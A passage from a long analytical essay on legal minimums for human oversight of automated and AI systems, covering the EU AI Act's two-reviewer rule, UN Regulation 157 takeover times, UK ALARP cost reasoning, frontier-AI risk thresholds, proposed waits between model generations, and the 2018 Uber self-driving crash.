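The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not mention cost. If a stadium's cameras flag a visitor when only one trained person is on duty, the stadium may not act on the match until a second has also confirmed it.

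The word "separately" matters as much as the number of checkers. Suppose each checker misses one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both, but if the second checker copies the first, one in ten still does.

The Commission's 2021 draft already required two people, and the negotiators added that the two must work separately and be competent. The Act's preamble justifies the extra check by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but does not explain why two people are enough. It also allows one of them to be the person operating the system. The drafters probably chose two only because it is the smallest number that provides a second opinion.

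The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers applying it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the protection may be missing where people need it most.

The exception applies only where the law provides for it, so a police force cannot decide for itself that a second officer is too expensive. This is stricter than the gross disproportion test, in which the duty-holder makes the first calculation. But the state that passes the law also pays the officers, so Article 14(5) sets a firm minimum for private companies and a much weaker one for governments. The rest of Article 14 still applies to both.

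### Ten seconds to take back the wheel

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways while the person behind the wheel does something else. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. According to a copy of the amended text on MarkLines, a car industry information service, the system must manage all situations while it is driving, including failures. When the driver has to take over again, the system issues a "transition demand" and must stop any activity unrelated to driving on the car's own screens.

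If the driver does not respond to a demand to take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and can bring itself to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, according to a paragraph of the regulation quoted in slides by Eriksson, a researcher on automated driving. A manufacturer therefore cannot shorten the wait to three seconds to save money on longer-range sensors.

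An earlier UN group working on automated steering had considered much shorter transition times. In November 2015 it discussed a Japanese driving simulator study. Japan suggested between two and four seconds, depending on the situation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015). The car manufacturers' association, OICA, said four seconds should be enough. Sweden had concerns about the figures, and the Netherlands thought they might be too low.

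The group settled on four seconds for normal conditions, according to its minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The chair expected manufacturers to be able to achieve this by the time the regulation took effect. The group therefore considered what cars could do as well as what drivers needed when it set the minimum.

The figure for lane keeping systems, ten seconds, was more than twice as long. In *Automated Vehicles Bill Committee*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the British minister Davies (2024) wrote that it was informed by research in several countries on drivers of different experience and backgrounds who were doing other things while the car drove. Davies did not name the studies or explain why they pointed to ten seconds rather than eight or fifteen. The evidence may have supported a range, from which the negotiators picked a round number.

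Ten seconds is not enough for everyone, since some of the 97 participants in the Department for Transport's simulator study *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) took longer. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to be able to stop itself. Designers of AI agents could take the same approach by having an agent cancel a payment unless somebody approves it, so that a missed review makes a bill late but does not let a theft through. If the agent instead sends the payment after an hour because nobody objected, the delay protects customers only when someone is watching.

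### Fixed risk thresholds for frontier AI

Two reviewers and ten seconds are minimum amounts of oversight, whereas *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a maximum amount of risk for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm beyond which a developer must do more. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

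Most AI developers that have set thresholds base them on a model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to choose these capability thresholds. For example, a regulator might require that the chance of a developer's agent causing £1 billion of damage stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. After working out how such damage could happen, the developer might conclude that an agent able to break into a bank's network unaided would exceed that limit unless a person approved each of its connections to outside computers. The developer could not release such an agent without the approval step, so the risk limit would have set a minimum level of oversight.

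A risk threshold chosen in advance makes it harder for developers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. It also lets them compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and use cheaper safeguards as long as the risk stays below the threshold.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, nobody fully understands why AI systems fail, and a company that wants to launch has an incentive to underestimate it. Regulators would also have to specify which risks a company must count. If each developer counted only the risk it added beyond what rival systems would cause anyway, all of them might behave recklessly because they expected the others to.

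Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds should "inform", but not "determine", decisions until risk estimates improve. Under their proposal, a company might keep a capability threshold that appeared to allow too much risk, because the capability was very beneficial or the estimate unreliable. The proposal does not yet set a minimum that applies whatever the cost, since large enough benefits could still justify going below it.

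Developers and legislators have adopted thresholds more readily than probabilities. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capabilities, safeguards or estimates of risk. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define levels of risk by capability, with the option of adding risk estimates, and to proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe partly by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage from one incident. Under that law, large developers must publish their thresholds but can choose where to set them.

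Neither the code nor the California law specifies how improbable a catastrophe must be. A developer can therefore lower its own minimum when a safeguard becomes expensive, although the code and the law both require it to explain its approach. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the thresholds, because companies do not bear most of the harm.

### The objections

Critics of floors can fairly call the numbers arbitrary. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills fifty people comes from industrial sites on Canvey Island, on the Thames. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger, ministers decided it was just tolerable once the sites had made improvements. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. They found that most regulators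 seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries.

A 100,000-fold variation is hard to defend. The objection is weaker against a rule such as ten seconds, because nine or eleven seconds would protect drivers about as well, but one second would not. If the rule gave no number, someone at the manufacturer would still have to decide how long the driver gets.

Cost can also legitimately influence where a limit is set. HSE's 2001 document describes maximum exposure limits for dangerous substances, which an expert committee recommended after considering social and economic factors. Once a limit was in force, an employer could not use lack of money as an excuse for exceeding it. Koessler and colleagues likewise think that regulators should always consider benefits when setting a threshold, even if nobody may consider them when applying it.

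Numerical requirements also become outdated. Regulation No. 157 originally covered speeds of up to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The ten seconds stayed the same, but a car travels about 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so it has to recognise trouble much further ahead at the higher speed.

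But the time people need to put down a magazine does not depend on the car's speed. A minimum based on human abilities may last longer than one based on what machines can do, such as the old speed limit. Britain's approach to automated vehicles makes the minimum easier to update. As Davies explained, the Automated Vehicles Bill required enough time for the person to prepare, regain awareness of the road and take control, and left regulators to set the length for each use. A law on AI oversight could similarly require enough time for a competent reviewer to understand an action, and let a regulator decide how many minutes that takes for payments or prescriptions.

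The most serious objection is that a ban may leave people with something worse. Croft and Bryant's *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector* describes a British project to build a new facility for processing fissile material. The designers tried to remove human error from the system controlling the material's movement, and set a target of no more than one failure in 100,000 years. They scrapped the system when the target proved unachievable. They had lost sight of the need to leave an older, more vulnerable building, a move that would have improved safety significantly.

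A minimum oversight rule can also harm the insulin patients it is supposed to protect. If the preset night-time dose causes more emergencies than the software would without a nurse, switching the software off would put them in more danger. ONR's exception for cases with no safer alternative deals with this without bringing cost back in, because it compares one danger with another. The company would have to show that the patients would be in more danger without the software, and it could not use its own savings to justify the exception.

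Companies may not always know what people would do instead of using their products. HSE does not expect a railway operator to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because the operator cannot control or predict their choices. HSE thinks the government can properly consider this. An AI company's predictions about what its customers would do without its product also deserve some scepticism, especially as the company profits from them. Whoever sets the minimum can investigate the alternatives beforehand and add an exception if the evidence supports one.

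Any such exception should be temporary. For nuclear sites where the risk has become unacceptable for a time, ONR expects the operator to control it and reduce it as quickly as is reasonably practicable. While it recruited nurses, the insulin company could keep its software running at night on the same terms and stop enrolling new patients. If it had persuaded its existing patients to give up a safer pump, it would have created the emergency it was using to justify the exception.

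## Whether lost benefit counts as a cost

Lost speed and output are often a greater burden of oversight than wages and equipment. Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI agent to approve repeat prescriptions, and the designer considers holding each approval for two hours so that a pharmacist can check it. Some customers would order elsewhere, and the pharmacy would lose that profit. Others would stay and get their medicine a day late. A few would run out and call their doctors, who would have fewer appointments for people who have never used the pharmacy.

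The duty-holder bears the lost profit, users bear the delay in getting medicine, and society bears the missing appointments. A company arguing against a pause will usually mention all three. British regulators count only the company's own loss when they judge whether it has met its duty, while negligence law also counts other losses.

### The company's own lost production

According to the draft checklist in UKOPA's files, HSE lets a company count as a cost the production it will keep losing because of a safety measure, for instance because the measure slows the work. The pharmacy could therefore include the orders it would lose each year to the two-hour hold. A company can also count business lost during a shutdown, but only if it shuts down solely to install the measure.

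A company cannot count the full value of production it merely postpones, because a sacrifice means a cost it cannot recover. If an oil company stops a platform for safety work, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. It may count only the interest on the delayed income, its running costs during the work, and any extra costs at the end of the field's life. HSE's test is whether the plant's life depends on running time or calendar time.

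The distinction can shrink a claim. Suppose the pharmacy normally makes £50,000 a day in profit and closes for two days to install a stop control. If four-fifths of the customers wait and order on the third day, it loses £20,000, not £100,000. Interest on the other £80,000 for two days is about £20 at 5% a year. A company that relies heavily on lost production must also show that it could not do the work during planned downtime. That would be difficult if its software already goes offline every week for updates.

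HSE does not require companies to consider what an accident would do to their reputation, share price or customer base. A pharmacy that poisoned a customer might lose far more business than the hold would cost, but it can leave that loss out of the calculation.

### Losses to customers and to society

Under the checklist, a company must count safety benefits to its workers, the public and the wider community, and can count environmental damage that a measure prevents, but it does not count costs that fall on others. It could therefore count the river pollution that a new filter at a power station would prevent, but not the extra gas the country would burn if installing the filter delayed a clean power station.

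This makes some sense, because the company would be estimating its customers' losses and would have an incentive to overestimate them. Its lost profit also reflects part of what customers lose, because people buy only what they value. But a patient who would have paid £9 for a £6 delivery loses £3 that doesn't appear in the pharmacy's accounts. A free public clinic makes no profit, so it might be able to claim only a smaller sacrifice than a private clinic that treats the same patients, even if the patients lose just as much.

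The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance agreed between regulators and the nuclear industry, states the rule most plainly. Under paragraph 33, "only the risk and sacrifice associated with that dutyholder's business are relevant" to compliance with the ALARP duty. The guidance applies only to nuclear sites and adds no new requirements, but it treats costs the same way as the checklist.

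The prospect of losing wider benefits can still lead the regulator to treat a shortfall more leniently, but it does not excuse the shortfall. ONR may find that an operator has not fully complied but let the project move to its next stage anyway. When deciding this, it can consider some effects outside the operator's business, such as the risk to other duty-holders, if it has the legal authority to do so.

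Environmental law treats lost benefit differently. Operators must use the "best available techniques" to limit pollution, but under the same guidance, wider social, economic and environmental factors can count in judging whether they have complied. An operator who thinks a filter would delay cheap electricity can include this in its case to the Environment Agency, but ONR would have to disregard the delay when judging compliance with the safety duty.

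Fingleton illustrates how large the excluded benefits can be. One reactor at Hinkley Point C could produce about 12 terawatt hours of electricity and avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year, so a safety change that delayed it by a month would forgo about 400,000 tonnes of that saving. Regulators cannot consider such losses in individual decisions. Fingleton argues that the government should consider them when it decides how much risk is tolerable, relying on the same HSE principle that leaves rail fares and road deaths to ministers.

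The estimate of 4.8 million tonnes is based on the assumption that gas would fill the gap. Stirling and Johnstone object that the government has never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If wind farms would have supplied the electricity instead, much less would be lost through the delay. The pharmacy's claim has the same weakness, because the hold would only mean a short walk for its customers if they could collect their tablets from a nearby shop.

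According to Fingleton, regulators have sometimes used "trouble", one of the sacrifices in Asquith's test, to consider whether a nuclear plant should keep operating. The rules on counting lost benefits may soon loosen, because the UK government plans to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth. HM Treasury's *chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* calls this a "secondary mandate", which suggests that safety should prevail in a conflict. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR's chief executive has since promised to be more agile in enabling nuclear projects while remaining "unwavering on safety".

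These changes concern what the regulator may consider, so they would probably not change what an operator must do. The operator's duty would change if the promised definition of "grossly disproportionate" included another of Fingleton's suggestions, that duty-holders should consider whether a measure might prevent a "desirable activity". Negligence law already uses that phrase.

### Social value in negligence cases

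Under section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, a court deciding a claim for negligence or breach of statutory duty may consider whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity, altogether or to a particular extent, or discourage people from helping with it. Fingleton's wording closely follows this section.

The best-known case, *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), came three years earlier. An eighteen-year-old dived into shallow water at a country park, hit the sandy bottom and broke his neck. The council had put up signs forbidding swimming and planned to plant over the beaches to keep people out of the water, and he argued that it should have done the planting sooner. The House of Lords found for the council, mainly because the danger came from the dive rather than the state of the lake. Lord Hoffmann also thought that a court must weigh the social value of an activity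 along with the risk and the cost of precautions. Most visitors sunbathed, paddled and played with their children safely, and planting over the beaches would have stopped them.

Planting was cheap, so its cost would have been a poor excuse for not planting if only the council's own losses had counted, because the lost afternoons were a loss to other people.

Lord Hoffmann also thought adults should be free to decide whether to take an obvious risk. That reason applies less well to automated systems. Someone who dives into a lake has made that choice, but a person whose medical records an AI agent leaks has usually not agreed to anything. A system's social value is a weaker reason for leaving out oversight when the people who benefit are not the ones in danger.

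The 2006 Act does not apply to prosecutions under the Health and Safety at Work Act. So a designer could in principle defeat an injured customer's negligence claim by showing that a longer pause would have ruined a valuable service, and still be convicted for failing to provide it.

### Counting benefits as part of the risk

Another proposal, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), defines "model risk" as the expected impact of using a model, with good outcomes entered as negative numbers. A system that saves a great deal of money or prevents other accidents can therefore have a lower model risk than a slower system that makes fewer mistakes. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation, but the paper is not HSE policy.

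Their example is software that checks X-ray images of welds for defects. They trained an image classifier, tested it on 246 images and used its error rates to compare the cost of three arrangements. In the first, a human inspector examines every image for £350. In the second, the software decides alone. In the third, a hybrid, the software sends an image to the inspector only if it flags a possible crack or "lack of penetration", where the weld has not gone deep enough into the joint.

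| Actual condition of the weld | Inspector examines every image | Software alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

These are average costs per image, including repairs and the expected cost of failures. The software is cheap when the weld is sound, but it occasionally passes a defective one, and a missed defect can cause a pressure vessel to burst. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The calculation assumes a perfect inspector. Di Francesco and colleagues admit this is unrealistic but use it as the hardest comparison for the software.

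This is an even balance, because a pound saved on inspections offsets a pound of expected harm. Applying a disproportion factor of 3 to the failures would raise the required share of sound welds from 84.5% to about 94%.

The example also leaves out the hardest part of the question, because all the savings go to whoever pays for the inspections. HSE would already let a company count those as ordinary costs. The definition would also let a company include benefits to users or to society, but the example doesn't show how to check a company's estimate of them.

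The paper is more useful for its point that existing practice has risks too. If the alternative to a fast system is a slow one, people may be hurt while they wait.

### When the pause itself endangers people

In the port yard, the longer pause cost the operator money but did not put anyone in danger. In emergency medicine, a delay can cause deaths. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank arriving patients by urgency, and ten gravely ill patients die each year because it ranks them too low. Having a nurse confirm every ranking before it took effect would prevent six of these deaths. The check would take four minutes and cost the hospital £1 million a year. But for a hundred patients a year, every minute of waiting adds one percentage point to their chance of dying, so the four-minute delay would cause about four deaths.

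The hospital could describe these four deaths as a benefit lost to its users. Under the checklist's rule, it would ignore them because they are not its own costs, and the check would appear to save six lives. To be fairer, the hospital could add the four deaths to the cost of the check at £2.5 million each, but the disproportion factor would still multiply only the six deaths prevented. With a factor of 10, the hospital would have to introduce the check even if the waiting killed 59 people a year.

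Neither method makes sense, because the four deaths are the same kind of thing as the six. The pause has moved danger from patients whom the software ranks wrongly to patients whom it ranks correctly. The hospital should subtract the four from the six before it considers money or applies any factor. If the check took ten minutes and caught the same mistakes, ten patients would die waiting, and the three methods would give these results at a factor of 10:

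| How the hospital treats deaths from waiting | Four-minute check | Ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Required | Required |
| Adds them to the cost | Required | Required |
| Subtracts them from the deaths prevented | Required, saves two lives | Ruled out, costs four lives |

Courts have long treated danger to life differently from lost profit. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firemen were hurrying to free a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle. They carried a large jack on a lorry that had no means of securing it, and the jack slipped and injured one of them. The Court of Appeal held that the fire service had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning thought the injured man would have won if a business had taken the same risk for profit, but said that "the saving of life or limb justifies taking considerable risk".

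A net reduction in deaths does not make the check fair to everyone. The four people who die waiting for it would have lived under the old arrangement, and nobody asked for their consent. Before accepting those deaths, the designer should look for a version of the check that avoids them. The hospital could act at once on every "urgent" ranking and have the nurse check only the patients ranked as able to wait. All the gravely ill patients with the wrong ranking are in this group, so the nurse could find as many of them as before without delaying patients who cannot spare four minutes.

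This works because the designer delays only the decisions that are dangerous if wrong. It also lets a regulator test a company's claim that pausing would endanger people. The company should be able to identify who would come to harm, estimate how much each minute adds to the danger, and explain why it can't exempt those people from the pause. The maker of a shopping assistant could not meet the first of these requirements just by saying that some customers are in a hurry.

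The nuclear guidance supports treating these deaths as risk. Under it, operators should consider "consequential risks", including those that move from workers to the public or from present to future generations. But paragraph 33 creates a problem when the danger moves to another organisation. If the check lengthened the queue so much that ambulances went to a neighbouring hospital and patients died waiting there, the first hospital could arguably leave those deaths out of its assessment. Fingleton describes a similar problem in defence, where delaying safety improvements at a dockyard could make operations at sea less safe. No single body there has a duty to reduce the total risk, and the government has promised a system for managing it.

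### A wait before one model helps build the next

Some AI developers make the lost-benefit argument on a far larger scale. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still calls for slower progress, to give safety work time to catch up.

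Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. One is a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The delay would add oversight capacity by giving people time to examine the new model before relying on its work. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait and has put off pretraining its next model (the longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

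The developer's own loss is the easiest part to assess. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, but an AI model has only a short time to sell before rivals overtake it. Under HSE's test, a company that waited alone would therefore lose sales rather than postpone them. If the law made every company wait, most sales would only be postponed.

Even a large loss would rarely be grossly disproportionate to the risk if the risk is as great as developers fear. Suppose a 75-day wait cost a developer £5 billion. At £2.5 million per prevented death and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to wait if doing so prevented 200 expected deaths, which is equivalent to reducing the chance of killing eight billion people by 1 in 40 million. A developer who thinks a wait is worth writing into law presumably expects it to reduce the risk by more than that. Investors did not seem alarmed, since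 Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although they had fallen the week before and the proposed law would also slow its competitors.

Delayed cures are more serious and belong in the same category as deaths in the hospital queue. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and each day of waiting delayed this by a day, a 75-day wait would lead to about four million more deaths. The wait would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by at least 1 in 2,000.

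That estimate is much too favourable to the developer. Its researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and clinical trials would take years either way. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But anyone who expects benefits on this scale has a reason to make the wait no longer than is needed to find problems.

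### Can a rival make a safeguard impracticable?

Another objection to waiting is that China will not wait. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In the November essay, Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

A rival's conduct can make a wait more expensive but not physically impossible. Lost sales are the weak part of the case against waiting, as the £5 billion example suggests. A British factory owner cannot leave a machine unguarded just because factories abroad do, even if customers prefer the cheaper foreign goods. A domestic law requiring a wait would also keep American developers on equal terms with one another.

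The better version of the argument is that waiting may increase the danger, because a careless developer may take the lead and cause the disaster that the wait was supposed to prevent. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if a careful developer carries on, 1.5% if it waits and keeps the lead, and 6% if a rival with poorer safeguards takes the lead. Waiting is then safer as long as it raises the rival's chance of taking the lead by less than about 11 percentage points. If it raised that chance by 5 points, the overall risk would fall to about 1.7%, but at 15 points it would rise to about 2.2%.

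So the answer depends on the size of the lead and how much of it the wait uses up. One 75-day wait would matter little to a developer a year ahead of its nearest rival. Five waits, one for each much stronger model, could use up the whole year if the rival did not slow down and the developer lost 75 days of progress each time. The loss should be smaller, for the same reason that the delay to cures would be.

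Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accepts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that China's conduct matters but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. A company pleading impracticability treats its rival's behaviour as fixed, while Lifland thinks negotiation could change it.

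Paragraph 33 would exclude the danger from a rival altogether, since a Chinese laboratory's risk has nothing to do with an American company's business. This would sometimes ignore a real danger, as it does with the ambulances. But admitting the argument freely would be worse, because a company that pleads competition usually gives its rival the same excuse. The American and Chinese companies could each cite the other, and both would be excused from a wait that either could have accepted if the other had waited too.

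Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he does not think competition excuses every level of risk. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that the company considers some delay practicable even while its rivals are free to race. The wait in the proposed law is 46 to 76 days longer, and that difference may be roughly the extra delay Anthropic is unwilling to accept alone.

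Whether those extra days are practicable depends partly on how far behind the nearest rival is and how much ground a developer loses by waiting, which someone outside the companies would have to measure. Anthropic's six-week training delay could supply some early evidence, although rivals may catch up during it for unrelated reasons. The most direct test would be to offer China the same wait, with inspections that both sides trusted. American developers could no longer argue from competition if China accepted, and they would still need evidence about the size of the lead if it refused.

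In Britain, Parliament or a court could settle whether danger that a safeguard moves outside the duty-holder's business counts when judging compliance. Until one of them does, the pharmacy can count its lost orders as a cost, and the hospital can subtract deaths in its own queue from the safeguard's benefit, but a developer could not rely on what might happen in someone else's laboratory.

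## How much risk oversight removes

In the port yard, the second supervisor prevented 0.016 deaths a year. That number was an invention, and a real operator would need a real one, because every test that weighs cost against benefit depends on how much risk a measure removes. For oversight, that depends on three steps, noticing, judging and acting in time:

risk removed = expected harm × chance of noticing × chance of judging correctly × chance of acting in time.

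The chance of success at each step assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If a reviewer notices 80% of an AI agent's bad payments, judges 75% of those correctly and stops half of the correctly judged payments before the money leaves, the reviewer prevents 30% of the harm. Harm from mistaken interventions, such as blocking a good payment, reduces this benefit. Because the chances multiply, a company can spend heavily on one step and gain almost nothing if the chance of success at another is close to zero.

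### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured delay mostly in cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a film while the car drives itself. An alarm sounds because the road ahead is blocked, and the researchers record how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. The "time budget" is the time between the alarm and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation.

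Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies, with 520 average times from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Holding a phone or other device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so the averages are probably too favourable. A car owner might face a first request after months of uneventful driving.

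The average of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how long a car should wait for a driver to respond. As Zhang and colleagues point out, collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and the studies left out people who never responded at all. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their analysis cannot show what time budget would be safe.

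Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, make the same point about slow drivers. In one experiment they list, young drivers who were reading when the alarm sounded took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side, so a lognormal curve, which has such a tail, is a reasonable way to estimate how many drivers would be late:

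| Time allowed | Drivers not yet in control | Late drivers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.61 seconds (the average) | 41% | 41,000 |
| 7 seconds | 5% | 5,000 |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 800 |
| 15 seconds | 0.05% | 50 |

On this curve, extending the wait from 7 to 10 seconds prevents more than four-fifths of late takeovers. An engineer who knew only the average would miss this benefit, because by 7 seconds the average driver would already have had control for more than three seconds. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With an ordinary bell curve of the same average and spread, only 1 driver in 5,600 would be late at 10 seconds, rather than 1 in 125. Neither curve allows for a driver who has fallen asleep. No feasible delay would help that driver, which is why UN Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to be able to stop itself.

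Drivers can also take the controls before they understand the traffic around them. Many studies count a driver as having taken over once the wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Drivers can do either in a panic, and Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but dangerous responses when time was short. Researchers have often given drivers seven seconds to take over, but the 2013 experiment that popularised this figure found that drivers had a poor grasp of the surrounding traffic. The studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. In one from 2024, drivers took over in about 3 to 3.5 seconds on average whether they had 7, 11 or 15 seconds, and the researchers still recommended 15.

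A longer time budget for taking over is not always safer, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues would prefer the car to adjust the budget to the driver and the situation, but their account of how takeover time, budget and performance are related is a hypothesis they offer for others to test.

Records from real roads show faster responses. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably the manufacturers' test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, so this average is weak evidence of how quickly an owner watching a film would respond.

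### One operator instead of two

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash is one of the best-documented failures of human oversight because investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had a recording of almost everything the car and its operator did.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

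The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in emergencies so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not warn her that the delay had begun. When the second ended, the car sounded an alert and started to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

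Skipping the one-second pause would not by itself have prevented the collision. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of that second, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. Police later drove the same car towards an officer holding a bicycle, under the same lighting, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, which is almost ten seconds of travel at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

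When this operator began her training, Uber had two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made recording simpler, and having one person per car let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

A second person might have cut the time when nobody was watching by about two-thirds. If both people had looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, neither would have been watching about 12% of the time. The real effect could be larger, because few people would stream a programme beside a colleague, or smaller, if each relied on the other to watch. The 34% figure comes from only one person on one night.

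The NTSB did not estimate what the missing safeguards would have cost, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times at about 23 and a half minutes a lap, or roughly 19,600 hours in total. At an assumed $30 an hour, a second operator for all of those laps would have cost about $590,000. If that operator would have had a two-thirds chance of preventing the death, the cost per death prevented is about $880,000, well below the official values regulators use for preventing a death.

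This calculation understates what a second operator would cost for each death prevented, because it counts only the route where somebody died. Uber also tested on four other routes around Tempe and in other cities, and nobody could have known beforehand where the accident would happen. If all the testing came to ten times as many hours, the cost would be $8.8 million for each death prevented. If preventing a death is assumed to be worth $3 million, Uber would have had to provide the second operator under a disproportion factor of 3, which sets the limit at $9 million, but not if it weighed cost and benefit equally.

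Uber already had a cheaper safeguard, a camera facing the operator in each vehicle, but it looked at the footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe. Watching ten minutes of each operator's footage a week would have taken about 42 hours, or one full-time job, and an operator who looked down a third of the time would have been easy to spot. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

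### One person for many cars

Companies that run cars with nobody inside can have remote staff help many cars at once. The ratio of staff to cars can be a misleading measure of this oversight because it doesn't reflect the size of the team. Suppose one person helps 40 cars, each car asks for help every four hours on average, and each request takes three minutes. That person is busy half the time, so about half of the requests have to wait. If ten people share 400 cars, the ratio is the same but only about 4% of requests wait, because somebody is usually free.

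That advantage disappears when all the cars request help at once, such as when a power cut turns off the traffic lights. The last car would then wait two hours under either arrangement. A regulator would learn more from the waiting times in the worst hour of the year than from the ratio, and would also need to know whether a waiting car blocks an ambulance.

Remote staff who answer requests also cannot help with dangers that the car fails to recognise. The software in Tempe identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, so a request for help at that point would have come too late. Finding such failures requires a person who watches without being asked, and one person can watch far fewer cars than they can answer requests from.

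### Stop controls that nobody uses in time

The Uber car's operator could switch off the automation at once by braking, steering, accelerating, pushing down a red knob or unbuckling her seat belt. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The controls worked, but the crash still happened because she had not been watching.

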